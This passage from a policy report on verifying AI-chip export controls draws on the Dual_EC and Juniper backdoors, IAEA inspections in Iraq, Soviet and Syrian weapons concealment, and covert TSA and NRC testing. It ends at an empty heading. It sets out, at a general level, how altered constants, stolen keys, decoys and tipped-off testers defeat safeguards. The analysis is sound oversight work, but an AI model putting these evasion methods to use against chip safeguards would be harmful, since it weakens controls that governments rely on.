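In the toy version anyone could find the 3 by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with numbers of realistic size. The real Dual_EC uses points on an elliptic curve instead of powers. It also leaves a few bits out of each output, but the eavesdropper only has to test tens of thousands of possibilities to fill them in.

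Someone who chose P and Q independently at random would not know the secret linking them, but nobody can tell from the constants whether they were chosen that way. The NSA proposed Dual_EC to NIST, the US standards institute, which adopted it in 2006. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Lynch, cites a NIST cryptographer's account that the NSA had described its choice of Q in 2005 as made in a "secure, classified way". That description does not show whether the choice was honest.

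A year later, the Microsoft cryptographer Niels Ferguson pointed out the danger. Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Backdoor Only Possible Because Of NSA's Own 'Dual EC' Backdoor* credits him with uncovering a backdoor, but the mathematics shows only that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret, not that anyone did. The article also reports that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to adopt Dual_EC, and that the method was far slower than the alternatives. Both facts make an innocent explanation less likely. NIST has since withdrawn the method.

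### The altered constant at Juniper

Juniper used Dual_EC in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and governments used these firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between distant offices. Juniper replaced the standard's Q with its own, so a secret linked to the NSA's Q would not have worked. Customers still had to trust that nobody had kept the secret linked to Juniper's Q. Juniper also meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from eavesdroppers, but a flaw in the code prevented this step from running.

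Intruders then replaced Juniper's Q with another, probably in 2012, since Law Street Media's *Congress Questions Juniper Networks About Firewall Vulnerability* dates sales of the affected firewalls to 2012–2015. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, reverse-engineered the software and identified two vulnerabilities. One was an ordinary backdoor in the password check, which let an outsider log in as an administrator. The other was the new Q, which let a passive eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic.

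The intruders only had to replace a few constants to make the eavesdropping possible. The firewalls kept encrypting as before and gave no error messages. Customers got the altered software in a normal update or with a new machine.

### What remains disputed about Juniper

Nobody seriously disputes that the constant was altered or what the change made possible, but the public evidence does not establish who altered it. Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Ron Wyden that it believed a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit was responsible, but named no country. According to SecurityWeek, some people suspected the NSA, while Juniper thought a foreign government was more likely.

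Juniper's reasons for using Dual_EC are also unclear. FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021) reports that Juniper told Congress it had added the method at a customer's request, but would not identify the customer or say whether it was a government agency. NSA officials told Wyden's office in 2018 that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report on Dual_EC. His spokesman later said the agency could not find it, according to blog.cyberwar.nl.

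The members of Congress argued that the hackers had simply changed the key to a backdoor that already existed. Juniper replied that Dual_EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. The intruders may not have used Dual_EC to get into Juniper's network, but once they were inside, they could turn the firewalls into listening devices just by changing a constant in Dual_EC. If the generator had not had such a constant, they would have had to add something more conspicuous.

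### A maker that knew and a maker that did not

Asking the manufacturer would not have revealed the weaknesses in either case. Crypto's chief executives knew the truth and lied. Juniper could have sworn in 2014 that it knew of no unauthorised access, and by its own account that would have been true. Penalties for false statements might deter a company like Crypto, but a company in Juniper's position would have needed better control over who could change its code.

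Attestation would not have revealed the altered constant either, because Juniper had released the altered firmware itself and the firmware would have matched the published values. Similarly, a valid attestation from an AI chip shows an official that the chip runs what the vendor released, but not whether that release is sound.

### Keys that can change hands

Some chip safeguards would give a vendor or government a key that nobody else is supposed to have. If someone else steals it, the consequences depend on what the key can do.

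| Key | Intended use | What a thief could do | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-signing key | Let approved chips keep working | License smuggled chips | Probably not, because the chips just keep running |
| Shutdown key | Stop diverted chips | Switch off honest customers' chips | Yes, but only after the damage |
| Firmware-signing key | Repair and update chips | Install firmware that falsifies reports | Perhaps, if someone compares it with the official release |
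| Copies of chips' attestation keys | Help a vendor or agency check reports | Forge reports from any of those chips | Not from the reports themselves |

An intruder who could alter a licensed chip's firmware before its release might not need to steal a key, because they could add their own public key beside the licence provider's. The intruder could then license any chip with that firmware, and no customer would complain because genuine licences would still work.

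Sharing a key makes it more likely to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing its copy in any year. Over ten years, the chance that at least one copy leaks is about 18% with one holder and 64% with five. Crypto's secret also spread. The CIA history estimates that at least two countries, and possibly five or six, were reading Crypto customers' messages. Swiss intelligence joined in, and in 1988 Warsaw Pact services tried to obtain Crypto machines through intermediaries, perhaps to use them or to study them for weaknesses.

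This is an argument against powerful keys more than against chip safeguards in general. Location checks work without outside control of the chip, so an intruder who took over a landmark server could corrupt its measurements but could not shut down a data centre. Governments that also want remote shutdown should weigh the risk that an intruder could take it over.

### China's questions to Nvidia

The Chinese government fears that American chip safeguards could give the United States hidden access. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed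 that American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies mature. Its statement, as quoted in the article, identified no specific hidden function.

Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia denied its chips have backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control" them. In his August post, Reber added that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches. CPO Magazine notes that the post cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. The Clipper Chip came from a 1990s US government plan for encryption chips with built-in access for investigators.

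Neither the accusation nor the denial is strong evidence. Nvidia would deny a backdoor whether or not it had one, and Juniper's case shows that a company can be honest but mistaken. Beijing had reasons to discourage purchases even if the chips had no backdoor, since it wants Chinese companies to build up a domestic chip industry. It summoned Nvidia just weeks after Washington reversed a ban on H20 sales, according to Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

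The dispute also conflates location reporting, remote shutdown and access to customers' data. Security specialists cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* believe location can be verified without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality. A Chinese official might accept this and still worry about what a later update could add.

Mandatory tracking will make such worries harder to dismiss. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia. If cloud companies there have to install Nvidia's software, some Chinese tenants will be using machines that send telemetry to an American company. This data could show when a tenant was running a large job, though it would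 not reveal an AI model.

The same article puts US approvals for less advanced chips for Chinese buyers at about 880,000, but The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Nvidia is selling few H200 chips in China and that Beijing has been slow to approve purchases. Nobody has shown that fear of backdoors is the reason.

Another denial from Nvidia is unlikely to change Beijing's view. Letting Chinese engineers pick chips from ordinary shipments and examine both the chips and the firmware might do more, as such access probably did for the Swiss government. Nvidia would have to weigh this against the risk that the engineers would learn how to defeat the safeguard.

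## Cheating that arms inspectors missed

A government can cheat by doing the forbidden work where nobody checks, without breaking a safeguard or corrupting its maker. During the 1980s Iraq built a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors visited twice a year and found the material they were checking largely in order. The Soviet Union and Syria also hid weapons, under very different arrangements. Comparing the three cases gives some idea of whether inspections made other governments less alert.

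### What inspectors checked in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It also had an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Under these checks, which inspectors call "safeguards", Iraq listed its nuclear material and the plants that held it, and inspectors checked whether the material was still there.

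The declared plants were at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), they were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and took up little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors had no routine access to the rest.

A British Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the IAEA's reports before the Gulf War had indicated no significant diversion of the material under safeguards, but that Iraq had still got around the safeguards to seek a nuclear weapon (Hansard, 1991).

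Inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared work for a decade. Baute (2004), who led the IAEA's Iraq office, explains in *Timeline Iraq* that governments expected members of the treaty to keep their promises, so they asked the agency only to verify what each state declared. He blames the whole international community for not looking for undeclared work.

### What they found after the war

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. Iraq first denied having any such material, then admitted nine days later to some material and plants that the IAEA had not known about.

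The first inspection team arrived in May and quickly located most of the material that had been under safeguards. Iraqi staff showed the inspectors the farmland where they had buried reactor fuel during the bombing, and helped measure the fuel. Iraq had little to lose by being honest about material that the IAEA already had on its list, so this cooperation was weaker evidence of good faith than it seemed.

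After the bombing, somebody had wrecked some of the buildings at Tuwaitha further and scattered debris to cover traces. Iraq claimed to have made transformers at another site, Tarmiya, but the inspectors saw a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets there. American experts who had worked on the first atomic bombs studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. By then, intelligence reports suggested that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that use large magnets and a lot of electricity.

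The second team looked for the magnets. Guards kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived at another camp unannounced. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

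In July Iraq declared three methods of enriching uranium and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It also admitted to having secretly produced six grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. In September inspectors acting on intelligence found documents in central Baghdad, including a progress report on the design of a weapon. Iraqi officials then held the inspectors in a car park for days to get the papers back. *L'AIEA en Iraq* (Dillon, 2002) cites the IAEA's 1997 conclusion that nothing indicated Iraq had succeeded in making a weapon.

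Measuring the declared material more precisely would have revealed almost none of this cheating. The inspectors made progress through surprise visits, outside intelligence, documents and swabs of surfaces, which they tested for tiny particles of uranium. An export official who has only location reports is in a similar position to the IAEA before 1991, because the reports cover only the chips on her list.

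### From confirming declarations to looking for omissions

Safeguards specialists call a declaration "correct" if everything listed is true, and "complete" if nothing is left out. In PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, a former official recalls that the Iraq case made clear that inspectors also had to look for undeclared work at places they already visited.

The IAEA already had some legal authority to look for undeclared material, but had made little use of it. It began to use that authority more. In May 1997 it also adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. States can choose whether to sign it.

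| | Older safeguards | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the declared material still there? | Has the state declared everything? |
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, related research, the manufacture of key equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors can go | Mostly agreed points in declared plants | Also other buildings on those sites, and some places elsewhere, at short notice |

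Baute believes that with these powers inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, since inspectors were already visiting the site twice a year. He is more cautious about the rest of the programme, where he thinks the agency would have learned more about Iraq's intentions from a fuller declaration combined with public sources and information from other governments.

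The protocol also changed what the IAEA can tell other governments. If a state cooperates fully, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that it has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. It did so for 72 countries at the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. The absence of this conclusion for a country is a warning to other governments.

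The IAEA can also decline to give even the narrower assurance. In January 2026 it told Iran that without declarations about certain nuclear plants and access to them, it could not conclude that nobody had diverted the declared material (IAEA, 2026). Other governments then know they have no assurance, which is much safer than a clean report that covers only a quarter of a site.

An equivalent for AI chips would require a buyer to declare all its data centres, including leased ones, and let inspectors enter any building on a campus, not just the hall with the exported chips. Inspectors could compare the buyer's list with chipmakers' sales records and with each site's electricity use, since an unexplained power supply was one of the first clues at Tarmiya. Harack and colleagues note that states can learn about the broad shape of a rival's computing and power infrastructure without its cooperation.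 They also assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centres, which would be harder to spot than Tarmiya.

### Did clean reports make governments less alert?

There is some evidence that people trusted the IAEA's safeguards before Iraq's cheating was discovered. *Lessons from post-war Iraq for the international full-scope safeguards regime* describes how the discovery severely shook public confidence in them. Iraq also bought much of its equipment abroad, and a government deciding whether to allow such a sale could have pointed to years of inspections that had found no serious violation.

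But some people kept looking despite the trust placed in the reports. Thorne mentions years of press speculation about secret work at Tuwaitha, and governments had some intelligence too. Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981 even though Iraq had accepted inspections, so at least one government did not rely on them. Mayhew (2023) writes that the Iraq case sped up a drive to strengthen safeguards, which suggests that some governments already thought them too weak.

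Several governments also had a political reason to ask few questions, because they wanted Iraq to hold out in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. They may have used clean inspection reports as an excuse for a choice they would have made anyway. It is impossible to know what would have happened without IAEA inspections. Iraq might simply have used its declared reactor fuel for a bomb, and it did eventually try to recover highly enriched uranium from that fuel.

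Governments can also go wrong when they have no inspections. After inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, governments had to rely on satellite pictures, defectors' stories and records of attempted purchases. Baute recalls that people took the most pessimistic readings at face value. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Baute was defending his own office, but the invaders' search teams, which had a strong incentive to prove the IAEA wrong, later found nothing to contradict its report.

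The failure of 1991 was a poor reason to ignore the inspectors in 2003, because they had much wider powers by then and their earlier reports had been accurate about what they covered.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet case shows how long a state can hide a weapons programme when other states have no inspections to rely on. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of breaking it could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

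The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start, then expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States challenged this account in 1980 and kept accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but some respected American scientists found the meat story believable. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

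Western governments underestimated the programme for well over a decade, even though no inspection report could have falsely reassured them. This weakens the argument that clean reports explain Iraq's success, since a determined state can evidently hide a great deal without them. It does not refute the argument, because biological weapons are easier to conceal than uranium enrichment. A small laboratory with an innocent purpose can contain most of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory.

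Without an inspectorate, though, the United States did not have to explain away a clean inspection report when it accused the Soviet Union, but it also had no right to send anyone to Sverdlovsk. Inspections might have settled the matter within months, or Soviet officials might have staged a convincing visit and won the argument.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, soon after an attack near Damascus that US intelligence said killed more than 1,000 people. The Syrian government denied responsibility. The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says* reports that Syria, under American and Russian pressure and seeking to avert air strikes, agreed to disclose and give up its stockpile.

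The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, then verified a great deal of real disarmament. Its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria declared, and of all the declared chemicals that ships took out of the country in 2014. Al-Bab (2025) notes that people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left, although the OPCW had confirmed only the destruction of what Syria had declared.

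Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors began to find gaps in 2014, and by October 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. In May 2026 the OPCW still regarded 19 of 26 recorded problems as unresolved. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. Its teams had visited more than 20 of these and thought Syria should perhaps have declared at least four.

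The best physical evidence came after President Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that these included 42 aerial bombs, which Syria destroyed in August. He also reports that in November a team identified what looked like equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Ibrahim writes for Syria's state news agency, which has an interest in the story, but the head of the OPCW gave the figures. Russia, Assad's former ally, disputes the wider findings. Russia's ambassador to the UN said he had "reasonable doubts" about what the OPCW attributes to the old government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

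Verification may have made other governments less alert at first. Syria kept some of its weapons while the threat of air strikes receded, and in 2020 the OPCW demanded to know where Syria had made and stored the chemicals used in three attacks in March 2017. But the United States was already reluctant to strike in 2013, before the deal, so the inspections were not the only reason for its restraint.

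The evidence of continued alertness is much stronger in Syria than in Iraq. The OPCW kept telling governments in its monthly reports that it could not accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. In 2021, after Syria missed a 90-day deadline, members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country, according to Al-Bab (2021). Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that Syria regained those rights only in July 2026.

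The OPCW's reports therefore gave careful readers little false assurance. The OPCW could not make Assad open his sites, and alertness alone was not enough to find the 42 bombs. Cooperation has not solved every problem either. Before a visit in January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

BIS could copy the OPCW's practice of reporting the results of checks on listed items alongside whether the list is known to be complete. "All 10,000 listed chips answered" is much less likely to mislead if it is followed by "we do not know whether the list is complete".

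### How many chips to check

Even with a complete list, an inspector can rarely examine everything on it, so she has to take a random sample. For example, a country might have declared 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are missing.

Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that n checks all miss is therefore 0.99ⁿ. She wants this to be no more than 5%, so she needs

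n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 checks. This assumes that she might pick the same chip twice. If she never does, 298 are enough. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that a similar simplification in the IAEA's own formula changes the sample by at most three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

The sample size depends almost entirely on the share of chips that is missing. If 10,000 chips were missing from a million, 299 checks would still be enough. For 95% confidence, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the missing share, so one missing chip in a hundred requires about 300 checks and one in a thousand about 3,000.

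A clean sample cannot prove that no chips are missing. NAPPO, a plant-protection body whose inspectors sample shipments for pests, makes the same point about infestations. With 299 checks, the inspector has a 78% chance of detecting that chips are missing if 500 are gone, but a 26% chance if 100 are, so she must decide in advance how many missing chips would matter.

The IAEA calculates the chance of finding at least one falsified item if a state has taken an amount of material that could be enough for a nuclear weapon. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* assumes that a cheater would empty as few containers as possible, since each one is another chance of being caught.

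The same applies to chips of different power. A smuggler who wants the computing power of 1,000 old chips might need to take only 200 new ones if each is five times as fast. Finding one of those 200 among 100,000 chips takes about 1,500 checks. But if only 20,000 of the chips are new and the inspector samples those separately, the 200 are again one in a hundred, so 299 checks are enough.

### When the inspector cannot recognise a fake

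The discussion so far assumes that the inspector notices every gap she comes across. But a cheater may fill the gap with a decoy, as smugglers allegedly did with replica servers in the Supermicro case. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* teaches inspectors to separate the selection probability, which is the chance that the sample includes a falsified item, from the identification probability, which is the chance that the inspector then recognises it.

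Let p be the share of fakes and r the chance of recognising one. The chance of catching the cheating is

1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ.

With p at 1% and n at 299, it falls quickly as the fakes improve.

| Fakes the inspector recognises | Chance that 299 checks catch the cheating | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 598 |
| One in ten | 26% | 2,995 |
| One in a hundred | 3% | About 30,000 |
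| None | 0% | No number is enough |

In every row, she still has a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. In the last row, she could examine all 100,000 chips, including the 1,000 fakes, and pass them all.

The table's middle rows are also too optimistic, because they are calculated as if each fake passes or fails independently of the others. That is reasonable if somebody makes the fakes by hand and botches one in ten. But a smuggler who orders 1,000 identical replicas, or forges every report with the same stolen key, will usually fool a given test every time or not at all. In that case, "nine in ten pass" means there is a one in ten chance that the test works on this kind of fake.

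| Checks | Each fake has its own 10% chance of recognition | 10% chance that the test works on all the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 10% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |

With identical fakes, ten times as many checks barely help, and nothing takes the inspector past 10%.

A larger sample can make matters worse. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a buyer has swapped 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for fakes. She believes her test always recognises a fake, but it never does. After 299 chips pass, she lowers her estimate from 10% to about 0.6%. After 598 pass, she lowers it to about 0.03%. The true chance is still 10% because the test can't detect fakes, so the extra testing has only made her estimate less accurate and made her more likely to cut other checks.

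Money is often better spent on a stronger test than on a larger sample. Nuclear inspectors use several levels of test, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They count items to find missing ones, weigh them and measure their radiation to find partly emptied ones, and send samples to a laboratory to detect small shortfalls. The laboratory measures to within 0.1% to 1%, compared with 1% to 10% for on-site instruments.

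Cheating with chips can be similarly easy or hard to detect. An inspector who only counts servers will miss that two of a server's eight GPUs have been taken, but she could detect it by timing a large calculation shared among the GPUs, which would take about a third longer than it should. One GPU missing from a rack of 72 would slow the work by only about 1.4%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. She could detect that by asking each GPU for its own signature.

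Suppose 1% of servers are fake, and an inspector wants a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a glance costs $20 and recognises one fake in ten, she would need 2,995 glances, costing about $60,000. If a proper test costs $150 and recognises every fake, she would need 299 tests, costing about $45,000. If the fakes are identical, even unlimited glances might not reach 95%.

She can calculate n and choose a p that matters, but to find r she has to test how often inspectors recognise planted violations. She cannot calculate r or infer it from a long record of clean inspections.

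## Testing enforcement with planted violations

An agency that catches 15 smugglers in a year does not know how many it missed. An overseer can estimate this with a covert test, planting violations without warning and counting how many the agency detects. If the agency detects 15 of 20 planted violations, its miss rate (the share of violations it fails to detect) is 25% in the test. The rate should be similar outside the test if the planted violations resemble real ones.

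US auditors have used planted violations for years to test airport screening and the licensing of radioactive material. Some of the results were alarming, and in two cases the people being tested had advance warning.

### Airport screening

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs or oversees passenger screening at US airports. The department's inspector general sends undercover auditors to test the screening. In 2015, Good Morning America's *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, citing officials briefed on the results. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

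The inspector general, John Roth, could not give a figure in public because TSA classifies the results. In *TSA*, Roth (2015) told Congress how his office had run the tests. Auditors without special training tried to get through checkpoints at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners. CNN had reported dozens of airports. The results were consistent across all eight, and the causes included technology, procedures and human error. If the figure of 67 misses in 70 tests is right and the tests were typical, the true miss rate was at least 89%, at 95% confidence.

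TSA replied that the tests covered "only a discrete segment" of its capabilities and that the system as a whole remained effective, according to a statement quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*. Roth said the tests were designed to test the checkpoint as a whole. TSA is right that aviation security extends beyond the checkpoint to intelligence and watch lists, but those help little against unknown attackers. Roth pointed out that 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were unknown to the intelligence agencies.

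The Homeland Security Secretary responded quickly to the 2015 results. He ordered six steps, beginning with a revision of screening procedures (TheBlaze, *Homeland Security Secretary Responds Forcefully After Details of Alarming TSA Report*, 2015), and reassigned TSA's acting head (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests*). It is harder to tell whether screening improved. In the table below, the earlier rounds of testing come from Roth's testimony, and the later ones come from DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), a summary of DHS OIG (2022), and CBS News' *A security warning, buried*.

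| Year of report | What auditors tested | Result made public |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Body scanners then in use | Significant weaknesses |
| 2012 | Access to secure areas | Significant weaknesses |
| 2014 | Checked baggage | No improvement since 2009, despite over $550 million of investment |
| 2015 | Checkpoints | "Disappointing and troubling"; reportedly 67 of 70 missed |
| 2017 | Checkpoints | Weaknesses in screeners' performance and equipment |
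| 2022 | Checked baggage | Weaknesses in performance, procedures and equipment |
| 2025 | Checkpoints | Serious concerns; a key finding top secret |

Without official numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the miss rate fell after 2015. TSA set up a process that year to address weaknesses found in tests. Four years later it had not resolved any of them, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress and is quoted in Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*. HSToday reports that GAO staff had watched 26 of TSA's covert tests and thought the testing itself had improved.

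TSA also knew about the problem before the 2015 tests. Roth told Congress that the agency's internal tests had produced similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Any false assurance was therefore greatest among people outside the agency, who saw the queues and scanners but not the test results.

### When the people under test are warned

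Advance warning can make a test worthless. DHS OIG's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) confirmed that between August 2003 and May 2004, control-room staff at the airport followed testers on cameras and on foot and told checkpoint staff who was coming. A private contractor did the screening there under TSA's supervision. The contractor's staff gave evidence that the order to do this came from a TSA manager, but TSA's managers at the airport denied giving it.

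The close watch on checkpoints began because managers wanted the control room to react quickly to security incidents. In February 2003 a breach had emptied the largest terminal at an estimated cost of $800,000, and journalists had run their own unauthorised tests soon afterwards. The tip-offs ended when a control room employee refused to pass on any more descriptions. Checkpoint supervisors were still told when a test was starting until January 2005, when TSA stopped that too.

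San Francisco's airport later appeared to do well. *New TSA Report* (Schneier, 2007) relays press accounts of a leaked 2006 TSA report, which found that the airport's screeners were tested several times a day and caught about 80% of the fake bombs. The leaked report concluded that constant testing made screeners "more suspicious" and better at recognising bomb parts. This is a good argument for frequent tests. The tip-offs had supposedly ended by 2006, but anyone who wanted to copy San Francisco's methods would still have needed to know that they had happened.

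The second leak reached far more people. On 28 April 2006, when auditors had tested three of the 14 airports on their list, TSA's communications office emailed 388 staff a notice that described the testers and their methods. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it, according to DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). Four of the recipients worked at airports still to be tested, and nobody at TSA told the inspector general about the leak.

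TSA answered that airport police had spread the word first and that its duty officer thought the testers might be impostors. The inspector general did not believe this, because nobody had alerted the FBI or even TSA's own intelligence staff. Even so, someone who spots a person with false papers ought to warn other airports, and that warning looks much like a tip-off.

TSA also said there was no evidence that the email had affected any test, but the inspector general could no longer trust a good score at the remaining 11 airports. A bad score would still have been informative, since screeners who miss a fake bomb after a warning would probably miss it without one. If TSA had reported the leak at once, the auditors could have changed their methods and saved the rest of the programme.

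### Fictitious companies and radioactive material

GAO has tested whether a fake business can get a licence for radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these licences in some states, and state governments issue them in others. According to *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program* (Woodward, 2017), GAO recommended in 2003 that nobody should be able to buy such material until NRC had verified its intended use. Congress later asked GAO to find out whether NRC's response was good enough.

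In 2007 GAO set up two fake businesses and obtained a genuine licence for one, which GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes as existing only on paper. Investigators then secured agreements to buy devices that together contained a dangerous quantity of material.

After NRC tightened its checks, GAO tested them again in the first half of 2015, using three fictitious companies. GAO's *NRC Has Enhanced the Controls of Dangerous Radioactive Materials, but Vulnerabilities Remain* (2016) reports that licensing officials turned away two of the companies, but the third got a licence and commitments from sellers to supply a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. NRC learned of the test only in October 2015, after it was over, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

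According to NRC, GAO tried again from 2020 with five shell companies in four states. This time it focused on how sellers verify a buyer's licence, and its companies acquired material. GAO concluded that the verification process could still be compromised. The earlier gains in reviewing applications may still have held, because the two tests examined different steps.

Three applications are far too few to measure a miss rate, since one miss in three is consistent with any true rate from about 1% to 91%. But GAO did not need a precise rate to show that a fake company could get through, and a single success was enough for NRC to know where to look. The repeat visits were also useful because they let GAO check whether the earlier repairs had worked.

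### What a run of catches proves

Good results need many more tests than bad ones. The formula for sampling missing chips also shows what a perfect score proves. If enforcement catches all n planted violations, the highest true miss rate m that remains possible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a score only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agency catches all 30 planted violations, its miss rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it needs to catch 299 in a row.

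| Violations planted | Missed | The true miss rate may be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | Just under 1% |
| 473 | 1 | Just under 1% |

A single miss raises the number of tests needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473. The overseer should set the number of tests in advance, because otherwise it may be tempted to stop after a good run or to continue after a bad one until the results look better.

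Even a few tests can expose seriously flawed enforcement. If enforcement misses half of all violations, five tests have a 97% chance of revealing at least one miss. If it misses one in ten, ten tests have only a 65% chance. BIS could learn quickly from a handful of tests whether anything is badly wrong, but it should not claim that enforcement works just because it caught ten planted violations.

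### Violations nobody thought to plant

These limits apply only to the kinds of violation that the overseer planted, in roughly the proportions it planted them. Suppose that 270 of 300 planted violations are easy to detect and enforcement catches them all, while the other 30 are hard to detect and it misses 15. The overall miss rate is 5%, but a smuggler who knows which kind is hard to detect will always use it and get through half the time. An official should therefore ask for the miss rate for each kind of violation.

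The testers' skill also affects what a test can show. Roth's auditors had no special training, so their success suggested that experts would do at least as well. If the screeners had caught every auditor, experts might still have gotten through.

An independent red team, a group that attacks a system on the overseer's behalf using methods it chooses, can find kinds of violation that the overseer did not think of. A public bounty invites many more people to look. Neither can be used to estimate a miss rate, because attackers search for the weakest point instead of sampling typical violations. If a good team spends six months on a chip safeguard and finds nothing, the result is encouraging, but it can't be converted into a percentage.

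The methods work best in combination. If a red team discovers a new way to spoof the location check, the overseer can plant 30 violations of that kind, measure how often the rest of enforcement catches them, and plant another 30 after the repair. Bounties work better for testing chips and software than for testing people, since a researcher at home can examine a GPU but cannot test whether a BIS analyst reads alerts.

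### A programme for chip safeguards

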